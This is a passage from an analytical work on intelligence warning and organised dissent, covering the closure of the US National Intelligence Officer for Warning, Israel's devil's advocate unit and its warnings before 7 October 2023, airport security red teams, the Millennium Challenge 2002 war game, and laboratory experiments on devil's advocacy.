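The members conceded that no earlier bureaucratic solution had worked for long and that theirs would probably fall short too. Their proposals dealt almost entirely with how the agencies should produce and circulate warnings. None would have required recipients to respond to a warning, although the members acknowledged that policymakers often do not accept warnings. The post still had its old title when it ended, so the promotion either never took effect or did not last.

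### Abolition in 2011

According to Marchio, the agencies' focus on terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 reduced the warning officer's role. In 2004 Congress transferred the job of overseeing the agencies to a new Director of National Intelligence. James Clapper, who became director in August 2010, abolished both the National Intelligence Officer for Warning and the National Warning Staff in 2011.

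Two of his other reforms help to explain the decision. Clapper appointed a National Intelligence Manager for every region and major topic, according to *Change and Continuity* by Kojm (2015), who chaired the National Intelligence Council at the time. Each manager was accountable for the agencies' entire effort on that region or topic, so a separate official for warning could easily have looked redundant. Clapper was also shrinking his own office. *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), quotes him on cutting functions that were neither core missions nor required by law or executive order. The warning post had always rested on a director's directive, which a later director was free to withdraw.

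### Whether every analyst can be a warning analyst

Gentry and Gordon compare several ways of organising warning, five by Manosevitz's count. At one extreme, leaders act as their own analysts, as Stalin did in 1941 when he dismissed repeated reports that Germany was about to invade. At the other, an agency treats every analyst as a warning analyst and so has no warning specialists. Dedicated warning units fall between these extremes, as do hybrids that combine a specialist staff with the ordinary analysts. The American system after 1979 was a hybrid, and its abolition moved the country towards relying on every analyst for warning.

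Serious arguments support making warning everyone's job. An analyst who has followed the Iraqi army for ten years should recognise a departure from routine sooner than a generalist who covers the world. Specialist warning offices also cause turf fights, as the Strategic Warning Staff did before it opened. When one office is in charge of warning, everyone else may stop feeling responsible for it, which is close to what the 1992 task force found.

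Opponents reply that an ordinary analyst's daily work leaves little room for warning, for reasons Proctor describes. Customers mostly want current news, so managers assign it. Some offices judge staff by how much they publish, and a short item on yesterday's events is quicker to publish than a study of what might happen next year. An office also needs an agreed line on its subject, and the analyst who worked out that line is poorly placed to challenge it.

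Kojm's figures show how strong policymakers' demand for analysis can be. Between 2010 and 2014 the National Intelligence Council tripled its production of analysis for senior policy meetings, while its staff shrank by 6%. Most of its work responded to or anticipated policymakers' requests, and it started only a few major papers each year entirely on its own initiative. Kojm counts this as a success, with some justification, because the council also produced more long-term analysis, but policymakers seldom ask for a warning about something they have not noticed.

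Gentry and Gordon conclude that a small unit of senior analysts should do the warning and should be free to skip the usual clearance of text with other agencies. That would have kept compromise language out of the Watch Report. Manosevitz objects that they do not address the dangers of such a unit, including groupthink and the selective use of evidence. Clearance is slow and produces bland prose, but it also gives people who know the subject a chance to catch mistakes.

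Proctor takes a middle position, treating the individual analyst separately from the office. Grabo, Gentry and Gordon all believed that few people have the character for warning work. Proctor finds no good evidence that the qualities they list, such as initiative and a willingness to be wrong, differ from those of any good analyst. He argues that warning is distinguished by the habit of asking what could happen as well as what is most likely, and he thinks training can probably instil it. He is much less hopeful about whole branches, because their incentives would stay the same. He therefore wants some specialists to coordinate warning across an agency, with authority to assign work on occasion, and to support other analysts much as experts in analytic method already do.

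This seems the most sensible reading of the record, though the record is thin. Nobody has published a count of misses and false alarms under the different systems. The best-known recent American warning success, ahead of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, came eleven years after Clapper closed the office. But Marchio lists Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, also after the closure, among the major developments that the agencies failed to identify and warn of. Two cases involving the same country cannot settle the matter, especially since the agencies had unusually good intelligence about Russian plans in 2022.

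### A warning office in the White House

Clarke and Eddy would move warning out of intelligence. As Proctor describes their proposal, a "small, elite team" with a deliberately vague mandate would sit in the Executive Office of the President and look across all government departments for emerging threats. Clarke and Eddy also devised a "Cassandra coefficient", a framework to help decision-makers judge which warnings deserve attention.

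The people who received Allen's warning did not act on it, and a team that works beside the president's advisers is more likely to be heard than an official at CIA headquarters. It could also take up a warning from an engineer or a virologist on a subject that might fall outside any intelligence agency's remit.

Proctor doubts that the proposed office would avoid the problems of earlier ones. He thinks it would be suited to spotting new dangers and alerting leaders to them, but he cannot see how it would track a known threat for years or follow a fast-moving crisis. A small team would need analysts from other offices for both tasks. A vague mandate might make this worse, judging by the experience of the warning officer of 1979, who had to cover the world with two professionals.

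Dependence on the president is another weakness. White House staff may find it hard to warn that the president's own policy is heading for disaster, and a new administration can dissolve their unit without asking Congress. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, President Obama's National Security Council set up a directorate for global health security. John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, merged it into another directorate in 2018, less than two years before Covid-19 arrived. Whether the separate unit would have changed the response is disputed, but its short life is a bad sign for an office meant to watch for slow and unfashionable dangers. Clarke and Eddy's proposal would be stronger if a statute created the office and gave it a fixed staff and a right to see the departments' information.

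### What exists now

The Defense Department still has warning specialists. Its Defense Warning Network operates under a 2020 directive, and Proctor came from a warning branch of the Joint Staff. Outside the department, Marchio writes, officials have largely replaced the term "strategic warning" with "anticipatory intelligence", which means studying trends and changing conditions to see where they may lead. This is broader than warning, and an analyst can do it well without telling a particular official that a particular harm may be coming.

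Some of the offices that did this work have since closed or shrunk. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would cut her office's staff by more than 40%. She closed the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group, which produced a public report on global trends over the next fifteen to twenty years. She also cut back or absorbed centres that dealt with foreign influence, cyber threats, and weapons proliferation and biosecurity. Gabbard presented the cuts as a way to remove duplication, and other agencies do cover some of the same subjects, but the cuts fell heavily on units that watched for dangers other than conventional military attack. The result resembles Colby's 1975 arrangement, in which specialists warned of war and people with other duties were responsible for warning of nearly everything else.

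## Appointing an official dissenter: Israel's devil's advocate unit

A warning office looks for dangers that others have missed. A devil's advocate unit has the narrower job of arguing against whatever the organisation currently believes. Israeli military intelligence has had one for about fifty years. In September 2023 the unit's head argued four times that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, but the attack of 7 October still took the country by surprise.

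### Why Israel created the unit

Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft able to hit Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Its analysts interpreted the military build-up that autumn in light of this belief. On 1 and 3 October, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command, wrote that Egypt's exercise might be cover for a real attack. His superior did not pass the papers up the chain of command, and the war began on 6 October.

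After the Agranat Commission investigated the failure, military intelligence set up a department to dispute its own assessments. Israelis usually call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite stands to reason". *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), a Hebrew history of the unit from Maarachot, the Israeli army's publishing house, argues for making the unit permanent. It argues that analysts stake their identity on their intellect, so they defend their conclusions and rarely find their own blind spots. The book concludes that a culture of criticism needs an institution behind it, but admits that many heads of research bodies doubt the unit's value.

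### How it works

The unit is a small department headed by a colonel. It sits beside the much larger Research Division, which writes the assessments and is led by a brigadier general. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes a staff of experienced officers known for unconventional thinking. They criticise the division's papers and write their own, including papers on drastic changes that nobody else expects. Their memos go directly to the director of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so the Research Division cannot block them.

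The unit's most forceful product is a formal contrary paper, which sets out evidence and arguments for the opposite of the prevailing assessment. The unit's head does not have to believe the case it makes. If readers find that case reasonable, they are supposed to conclude that the prevailing assessment is flawed and re-examine it. In practice, they have been free to file the paper without replying.

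Individual analysts are also allowed to write memos disagreeing with their own department, but few seem to do so when it matters. Hardly any Research Division analysts did during the long argument over whether Israel should leave Lebanon.

### The record before 2023

The unit's most celebrated success came in the argument over Lebanon. Shmuel Even, Shlomo Kashi and Victor Israel tell the story in *The Devil's Advocate*, in a chapter they call subjective because Even and Kashi led the unit at the time. In the late 1990s Israeli troops held a strip of southern Lebanon, where the Shia movement Hezbollah regularly attacked them. The Research Division expected that if Israel withdrew without Syria's agreement, Hezbollah would extend its attacks into Israel.

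In March 1998 Even issued a formal contrary paper predicting that withdrawal would greatly reduce attacks on Israel, at least for some years. He argued mainly from the interests of Hezbollah and Syria. Both had long wanted Israel out of Lebanon, and heavy attacks across the border might bring its army back. He repeated the argument in May 1999. The leaders of military intelligence discussed his papers at several meetings and rejected them. The office of Ehud Barak, who became prime minister that summer, was more receptive to the unit, but Barak was already determined to leave Lebanon.

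Israel withdrew in May 2000 and attacks along the border fell, so Even's first forecast held up well. His second, that Hezbollah would not act against the northern border at all, was too strong. Hezbollah seized Israeli soldiers there that October, and another raid in 2006 set off a war. The unit had also argued that the danger was smaller than its colleagues thought, so a devil's advocate does not always argue for more alarm.

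The unit's warning about anti-ship missiles had no effect. In April 2003 Kashi was teaching a class of naval intelligence officers, who chose to examine whether Hezbollah had weapons designed to hit Israeli warships. The accepted view was that it did not, because there was no information about any. Kashi asked whether Iran made anti-ship missiles, which it did, and whether it would refuse to give them to Hezbollah, which seemed unlikely given what it had already supplied. When he asked whether Hezbollah might turn them down, the class laughed at the idea.

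Kashi searched the files afterwards and found several reports that Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles. Some of the reports pointed to the C-802 model. He wrote to naval intelligence, copying the Research Division, and received no answer. On 14 July 2006, two days into the war, a missile hit the Israeli warship Hanit and killed four of the crew.

Naval intelligence had drafted a reply in July 2003 but never sent it. The drafters wrote that they knew of the reports, and that Iran would have no reason to give such a sophisticated missile to a terrorist organisation. Kashi could easily have challenged that reasoning if he had seen it. He bears some responsibility too, because he did not write to the navy again, although he put the question in a file of unsolved problems and checked every month for new information.

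Kuperwasser writes that analysts respect the unit and take its conclusions seriously. He headed the Research Division when Kashi's letter went unanswered, so he may be describing how the unit was meant to work more than how it worked in practice.

Even and colleagues argue against judging the unit by how often it is right, because it costs so little that a few successes are enough to justify it. The salaries are small, but each paper also takes up readers' attention, and a mistaken one makes them less likely to trust the next. A fair assessment would need a count of the unit's mistaken challenges, which a chapter about selected cases cannot provide.

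### Four warnings in September 2023

By September 2023 most Israeli officials believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted to keep Gaza quiet. The head of the unit disagreed. He described his efforts to warn others in a letter dated 3 December, which Israel's Channel 12 obtained. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises the broadcast.

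| Date | Form | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Written paper | Decision-makers in the army and the government |
| 26 September | Second written paper | The same |
| 26 September | Talk | Military intelligence's annual strategic assessment session |
| 27 September | Talk | Weekly debate before the director of military intelligence |

His central claim was that Hamas "would soon launch a confrontation with Israel". He reasoned that Hamas could see two trends fundamentally changing its strategic situation. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

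The warning was correct and came at least ten days before the attack, but the letter's account of it includes no date, place, method or scale. "Confrontation" could have meant rocket fire, which Israel had faced many times, or violence at the border fence, and did not obviously mean thousands of fighters overrunning army bases and villages.

The letter, as reported, does not mention any reply or order that followed. On the night before the attack, intelligence officials still agreed that Hamas was in routine mode. The letter's writer had an obvious interest in showing that he had given warning, though the army could check his account against the two papers.

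### Ignored, or too vague to use?

On a sympathetic reading, the unit did what Israel had created it to do. Its head identified the most important assumption, explained why it might be wrong, and made his case to the people in charge. He could not order anyone to act, so if they left the assumption in place, they were responsible for the failure.

A critic could say it was unclear what ministers should do with the papers. Israel could not keep its reserves mobilised indefinitely on a warning that Hamas might act soon. Ministers were also used to general warnings. Amit Saar, the head of the Research Division, had written to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in March and July that Israel's enemies saw its domestic political crisis as an opportunity.

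Dissent also carries less information when it comes from someone whose job is to dissent. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 2% of periods end in an attack, and that the unit issues a warning like this one before half of all attacks. If it also issues such warnings in 10% of quiet periods, a warning raises the probability of an attack to about 9%, which is high enough to justify cheap precautions. If it does so in 40% of quiet periods, the probability rises only to 2.5%. These figures are invented, and the real frequency of the unit's warnings is not public. A reader can avoid this problem by evaluating the paper's arguments, but that takes time, and a busy reader will be tempted to judge the paper by its source.

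The papers were too general to justify mobilisation but specific enough to justify a serious review of whether Hamas was deterred. Military intelligence already had evidence that such a review could have used. According to IDA, a US defence research institute, a sergeant in Unit 8200 emailed the Gaza Division's intelligence director and other senior intelligence officers about Hamas's invasion plan in late September or early October: "It is no longer a plan only on paper." Nobody had the job of combining the sergeant's knowledge of how Hamas might attack with the warning from the head of the devil's advocate unit, who had the attention of ministers.

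Israeli intelligence had an institutional process for questioning assumptions, and it worked up to the point where someone had to respond. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* goes too far when it concludes that there was no effective process.

Military intelligence has since investigated its own failure, and the investigators recommended more diversity of opinion and more criticism inside the directorate, according to Ynetnews' *Examining the failures of Israel's intelligence on October 7*. These are sensible aims, but the devil's advocate unit was already offering both in September 2023. The public record doesn't make clear whether Israel has given the unit more staff, a higher rank or a right to have its warnings answered.

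### The American attempt after the same war

The 1973 war also surprised American intelligence agencies, a month after Colby became Director of Central Intelligence. On 27 October he told Henry Kissinger that "somehow we must build into our analytical process an automatic challenge" to the consensus. Marchio traced the proposal through declassified files. A memo to the agencies' joint board that December included the line "Everyone wants a challenge mechanism" and a prediction of a quarrel over the details.

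In January 1974 Daniel Graham, the general who ran Colby's staff for coordinating the agencies, had an officer play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts as an experiment. He also suggested adding a clearly labelled artificial dissent to estimates that the agencies approved unanimously year after year. His staff then spent most of 1974 on a study and interviewed current and former managers of analysis, most of whom opposed a permanent institution.

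Some of their objections were good. Analysts can correct a mistake more easily while drafting a paper than after finishing it, so managers wanted every office to question its own work from the start. They also thought that someone known to be playing a role would drift towards extreme positions. One National Intelligence Officer asked what policymakers could do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to think correct. George Carver, who supervised these officers, wrote in a memo entitled "Devilish Advocacy" that majorities are sometimes wrong but it is rash to assume that they always are.

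Even sceptics such as Carver accepted that some papers needed special care because a mistake could be disastrous. This follows from the cost-loss rule, since a view that is probably wrong is still worth considering if ignoring it could do great harm. Richard Shryock, who had led the agencies' review of their failure in 1973, wanted the challenger to help analysts instead of sending dissents to policymakers. He thought an outsider would do this best, because they would not share the specialists' preconceptions or read all the daily intelligence.

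The study noted that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real effect. In February 1975 Graham's successor, Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise. Carver would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate for a paper that was unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. The advocate would follow the paper from start to finish and collect other people's dissents. For the most dangerous subjects, he would also report in writing to the Director or the joint board.

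Marchio found no record that Colby ever ruled on the compromise. The proposal probably lapsed because nobody with power over it wanted it enough. Colby's staff had consulted the managers whose work the advocate would challenge, and the compromise let Carver, who had argued against a formal mechanism, decide when to use an advocate. Colby left office a year later. A review panel took on part of the role in the late 1970s, but the agencies did not set up dedicated challengers until after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

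### Designing a dissenter

Under the American compromise, somebody had to recognise that a paper was dangerous before appointing anyone to challenge it. This might have worked for a subject as prominent as Lebanon, but it would not have worked for Hezbollah's missiles, because there was no controversial paper, only a question that came up in a classroom. A permanent unit that chooses its own subjects can pursue such questions.

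But people get used to a permanent critic's warnings, as Even and colleagues concede. They also concede that the unit was much better at analysis than at persuasion. Rotating officers through the unit would bring in fresh thinking, but an officer who expects to return to the Research Division may hesitate to embarrass its head. *Intelligence Supervision*, Kobi Michael's review of the history for the Israeli security think tank INSS, mentions that Tamir Hayman, director of military intelligence from 2018 to 2021, decided to make the unit civilian. This could ease the career pressure on its members, though it might also lower their standing among officers. A workable compromise would be a rotating staff under a permanent head for whom this is the last post of a career.

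Wide access is useful, but the unit already had it in 2023, when its papers went to everyone who mattered. Higher rank might have helped more, since a colonel was disputing the work of a brigadier general's division. INSS reports that those who wrote the unit's history put more weight on personal trust, and think the unit is most effective when the director trusts its head. But a director who is confident in the prevailing assessment may see little reason to listen. Supporting the idea of dissent is not enough either. Aharon Haliva, the director in September 2023, had supported publishing the unit's history that same year.

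The most promising change would be to require a reply. Answering every memo would soon crowd out the Research Division's research, so the rule should cover only a few formal challenges a year. The head of the division would have to state in writing which arguments he rejected, what evidence would change his mind, and which easy precautions were worth taking in the meantime. Under such a rule, Kashi would have seen the weak reasoning in the navy's draft in 2003. In 2023, a ten-day deadline for answering the paper of 21 September would have expired on 1 October. The division might still have concluded that Hamas was deterred, but someone would have had to look for evidence that it was not, and Unit 8200, in the same directorate, had such evidence.

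## Red teams and the experimental evidence on assigned dissent

A devil's advocate can only offer an argument, which busy readers may reject, but a red team can sometimes settle the question by experiment. An investigator who carries a fake bomb through an airport checkpoint proves that it can be done. Yet US aviation officials received such results for a decade before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and airport security never improved for long.

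### Three jobs called red teaming

Some red teams attack a real defence, such as a checkpoint or a computer network, to see whether it holds. AI developers usually mean something similar when they ask outsiders to "red-team" a model. Other teams play the enemy in a war game or write about the world as the enemy might see it. A third kind criticises plans. US Central Command set up such a team in April 2006 to challenge common assumptions and anticipate unintended consequences, according to a Foreign Policy article quoted on the blog Red Teams.

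Each job makes different demands on the organisation.

| Step | Attacking a defence | Playing the adversary | Criticising a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Names the sites and methods the team may use | Gives the enemy aims, resources and freedom to choose | Says which plans the team reviews, and how early |
| Independence | Staff under test do not know when or how the attack will come | Organisers do not overrule the enemy's moves to protect a result | Critics do not work for the plan's author |
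| Access | Legal permission and realistic tools | Intelligence about the enemy, but not the other side's plans | The draft, its evidence and its authors |
| Reporting line | Someone above the managers who run the defence | Whoever will rely on the result | Whoever will approve the plan |
| Follow-up | Repair, then a second attack | A changed plan, then a second game | A written answer before approval |

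A red team may make no difference because its findings were wrong, unrealistic or too vague to use. Better people or methods could fix that, but they would not help if the findings were sound and nobody acted on them.

### The aviation red team before September 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created its red team in 1990, after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland. Four to eight agents travelled to airports in the United States and abroad and tried to get past security. The FAA's field offices also ran routine tests of passenger screening, which was then the airlines' responsibility. According to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2002), field inspectors had to put a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where the X-ray operator could easily see it, while the red team hid it among other objects, as a terrorist might.

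At Frankfurt in 1996, screeners missed the device in all 31 suitcases that the team sent through, and the FAA abandoned the rest of a planned series of 60. Bogdan Dzakovic, a member of the team from 1995, told the commission investigating the September 11 attacks that the team had breached security up to 90% of the time (Dzakovic (2003), in *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*). He accused his managers of suppressing the findings to protect the airlines.

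The inspector general found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, but he did find that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence and that the FAA's responses had not led to sustained improvement. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures, told the president that suppression and gross neglect would have had the same result.

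The findings got lost between offices. The team reported to FAA headquarters, which sent summaries to the field offices that supervised the airports. Headquarters also wrote to airlines demanding corrections, but the field offices typically saw neither these letters nor the replies. Headquarters did not track whether anyone had fixed a problem, and the team generally wasn't responsible for retesting. Nobody told team members what came of their work, which helps to explain why Dzakovic suspected a cover-up.

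The realism of the red team's tests also made it harder for the FAA to penalize failures. The FAA could fine an airline only for failing a test that followed standard criteria known to the screening companies. The red team's methods went beyond those criteria, so the FAA held that the results could not support a fine. This was fair to the airlines, but it meant that the only tests that could lead to fines were too easy. The FAA could have used the red team's results to make the standard test harder.

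The findings were of some use. The FAA had expected failure at Frankfurt and wanted figures to persuade Congress to pay for better detection machines. Its staff later trained the airlines' screeners there, and Germany agreed to add layers of security. Better bomb detection would not necessarily have prevented the September 11 attacks, because the rules then allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches.

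### Airport tests after 2001

The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over screening and promised to correct the FAA's mistakes. By 2003 its covert testers gave screeners immediate feedback. They also had a system for tracking recommendations, a rule requiring them to follow up with officials who did not reply in time, and a database for comparing an airport's results over the years.

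In 2015 a leaked classified report showed that TSA screeners had missed 95% of the prohibited items in a covert test (Government Executive's *TSA Chief Notes Progress After January's Passenger Screening Debacle*, 2015). The agency's acting head lost his job. Yet John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the test, told Congress that the findings had not surprised the TSA, because its own tests had produced similar results (Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*). By making the failures public, the leak made them much harder for the agency's leaders to tolerate.

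Roth thought that the new leadership had begun to examine the agency honestly. But another round of tests, at eight airports, produced results he called "disappointing and troubling", according to The Washington Times (2015). ABC News reported in 2017 that the failure rate was still around 80%. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) wrote that covert tests were still revealing "persistent and troubling problems".

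It would be unfair to say that the agency simply ignored the findings after 2015, since an organisation can take a warning seriously and still choose a remedy that does too little. Screeners also have a hard task, because they must find a rare, well-hidden object among thousands of harmless bags while passengers queue behind them. Investigators know the procedures better than most attackers do, so a 95% failure rate in their tests does not mean that a real attacker would succeed 95% of the time. Because the details are classified and the tests may have differed in difficulty, outsiders cannot tell whether 80% was an improvement on 95%.

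### The CIA's Red Cell

George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, founded the Red Cell the day after the September 11 attacks, according to Clement in the CIA's journal. An account reposted on the blog Isegoria quotes Tenet's instructions: "Tell me things others don't and make [senior officials] feel uncomfortable." By design, the first members included no terrorism experts and only one Middle East specialist. They wrote three-page memos with titles such as "How Usama Might Try to Sink the US Economy".

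Philip Mudd, a senior manager in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, did not object to the memos, but he always asked, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" The question was fair, because a Red Cell memo usually described a possibility that no particular official was responsible for preventing, whereas the aviation team could point to a checkpoint where screeners had missed a bomb.

Alternative analysis is easier to use when someone already has a decision to make. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, officials asked several groups of analysts to independently estimate the probability that he was living in a compound in Pakistan. The estimates reportedly ranged from about 40% to 95%. President Obama ordered the raid knowing how much the analysts disagreed, and the raiders prepared for various things that could go wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching guide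 *Red Team* lists the Red Cell's work before the raid among the successes of red teaming.

A red team can also fail to correct powerful people who listen to it. After the September 11 attacks, the Pentagon's policy office set up a small group to re-examine intelligence on terrorist networks. Critics accused it of finding the links between Iraq and al-Qaeda that its superiors already suspected. *Red Team or Red Herring?* (2021) argues that the controversy distorted later reforms as well as the public's view of the group, but agrees that the group did not help the intelligence agencies avoid failure over Iraq.

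### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military held a war game that cost 250 million dollars and involved 13,500 people. Congress had ordered it, and the organisers wanted to test the concept of rapid decisive operations, in which superior information would let American forces win quickly. The scenario was set in 2007. A "Blue" team of 350 played the Americans, and a "Red" team of 90, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a hostile Gulf state. The commander responsible for the exercise promised beforehand that Red could win.

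Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reconstructs the game from interviews and the official report. Blue issued an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. He launched missiles from the shore, aircraft and commercial ships, and sent in speedboats full of explosives. In five or ten minutes he sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

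The controllers refloated the fleet, and they had decent reasons. Real paratroopers and marines were available for only 36 hours to practise a landing, and stopping a three-week exercise at the first disaster would have wasted most of it. But the organisers should then have kept the original result and treated whatever followed as practice under different conditions, and they did neither.

*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2002), Van Riper's account, describes the changes. The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship, so that Blue would have enough of a fleet to continue. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The controllers told Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. Later they had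 Red's troops surrender two islands because Blue could not muster enough force to take all four. When Blue could not find Red's commander, they scripted his location every day until his scheduled death in the exercise.

Van Riper had opposed the concept before the exercise, so readers should treat his account with some care. But he rated each restriction by how much it would distort the results, and he called several of them minor. He also reported that a fault in the simulation had helped his own side by preventing Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When a retired naval officer recalculated the losses without any hits from these missiles, Blue lost only one fewer ship. The fault therefore cannot explain Blue's defeat, although the recalculation does not validate the whole simulation.

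Senior officers nonetheless told the press that the exercise had validated all eleven of its main concepts. Their command later conceded in its 752-page official report that scripting had "ensured a blue team operational victory". Van Riper gave six copies of his own report to the command's leaders and heard nothing back. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that requests secret documents, the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it.

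Blue's commander, B. B. Bell, did learn from the defeat. He became an advocate of red teaming and later ordered the creation of at least 20 red teams. He could do this on his own authority, but revising the official concept would have required agreement from people who were strongly committed to it.

### Experiments on assigned criticism

Cases like these cannot show how a group would have decided without a critic. Laboratory experiments can, because researchers assign otherwise similar groups to different procedures at random. Most have compared three:

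- **Consensus:** members discuss the problem until they agree.
- **Devil's advocacy:** half the group proposes a plan and the other half attacks it. The first half then revises the plan until both halves can accept it.
- **Dialectical inquiry:** the second half also writes a rival plan from opposing assumptions, and the two halves debate before choosing.

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan tested all three on groups of business students in 1986. Raters judged that both forms of organised conflict led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and that dialectical inquiry brought out the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and more willing to accept its decision, which matters if the same people have to carry it out.

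Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers, and organised conflict again led to better decisions. It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy worked better than simply receiving one expert's plan, while the case for dialectical inquiry was weaker. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from fifty years and found that experiments favoured devil's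 advocacy, while studies inside real organisations supported dialectical inquiry.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, asked whether a critic playing a role is as effective as one who means it. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. The experimenters had scripted every message the participants saw. All the participants favoured a low award. Some saw only agreement, while others saw one member argue for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were worded identically in both cases.

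Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

In the second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*) had groups discuss a management problem and then propose solutions. The experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with her assigned position, and one known to hold it. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three. The advocate known to hold her assigned position did no better than the other two, apparently because the experimenter had asked her to argue it.

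A larger experiment with working adults had a similar result. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and measured how much each group sought information that supported its first choice. Real disagreement among members reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

Nemeth's results don't rule out a benefit from devil's advocacy, because an assigned critic can be worth having even if a sincere one is better. Schweiger's groups did better with an assigned critic than with none. Schweiger's planners also had to revise their plan until the critics accepted it, while Nemeth's participants could read the objections and carry on as before. This difference may explain why criticism improved the plans in Schweiger's work and hardened opinions in Nemeth's, but no experiment has tested it in isolation.

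An organisation that already has a sincere dissenter should therefore let that person make the case. But some organisations have no dissenter, or have one who is too junior or too frightened to speak. Nemeth's scripts also gave the assigned critic arguments as good as the sincere one's. In a real agency, an assigned critic with a month to search the files may find better arguments than any existing dissenter has, as an officer in Israel's devil's advocate unit did with Hezbollah's missiles.

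### Tests on intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies also teach structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods intended to make analysts question their first ideas. In the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the analyst lists several explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

In a 2019 study, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned half of 50 intelligence analysts to use the method on a problem with known correct probabilities. These analysts were trained in the method but did not follow all its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. In a related 2018 paper, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found that the untrained analysts were slightly more accurate. Adjusting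 each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging across analysts, worked much better than the method and cut the error by 61%.

One experiment on one artificial problem is not enough to reject every structured technique. A small RAND pilot study in 2016 found that intelligence reports using such techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes. For warning, considering an outcome at all may matter more than a slight gain in accuracy. For example, nobody on the Israeli calls before dawn on 7 October 2023 pictured a mass invasion. But agencies have taught these techniques for decades on surprisingly little evidence.

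### What the experiments leave out

Experiments with student groups can show that a procedure changes how people think about a problem, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance. But a student group is a poor model of a ministry. The students have no careers at stake, have not spent two years defending a policy in public, and do not face the situation of a colonel disputing a general's work. Fjermestad notes that the experiments leave out leadership, which plays a clear part in the studies of real organisations. Ministers and generals might need organised dissent more than students do, but they also have more reason to resist it.

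The experiments also end before anyone has to act, for example by spending money or closing a checkpoint. They measure thoughts, ideas or the quality of a written recommendation. They therefore provide evidence that dissent can improve what a group knows, but little evidence about whether an official will act.

### Rules that connect findings to action

A red team usually has no budget for repairs and no authority over the people it tests, so someone else has to take responsibility for each finding. The four cases suggest rules that would make this more likely.

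Each red-team finding should have a named owner with the power to fix the problem. The FAA's field offices supervised the airports, but headquarters left them out of its correspondence with the airlines. The owner should have to reply by a deadline, and the red team should see the reply, because its members are well placed to notice an inadequate one.

The organisation should close a finding only after a second test of equal difficulty. A tracking system like the one the TSA adopted in 2003 can record that officials replied and that screeners attended a course, but only another attempt to get a hidden bomb past the screeners can show whether they now detect it.

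The results should also go to someone who does not run the defence and would not be embarrassed by them. The TSA had known about its failures from its own tests, but its leadership changed only after the public found out. Publishing every weakness would help attackers, so a legislature's oversight committee could receive the details, and the public could receive the overall failure rate after a delay. In a war game, organisers should record the first result before restarting, and they should attach the red commander's account to the official report.

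Even with these rules, a good red team will find more weaknesses than its organisation has the resources to repair. Leaving some unrepaired can be the right choice under the cost-loss rule, provided a senior official signs the decision and gives the reasons.

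## Setting evacuation triggers for hurricanes

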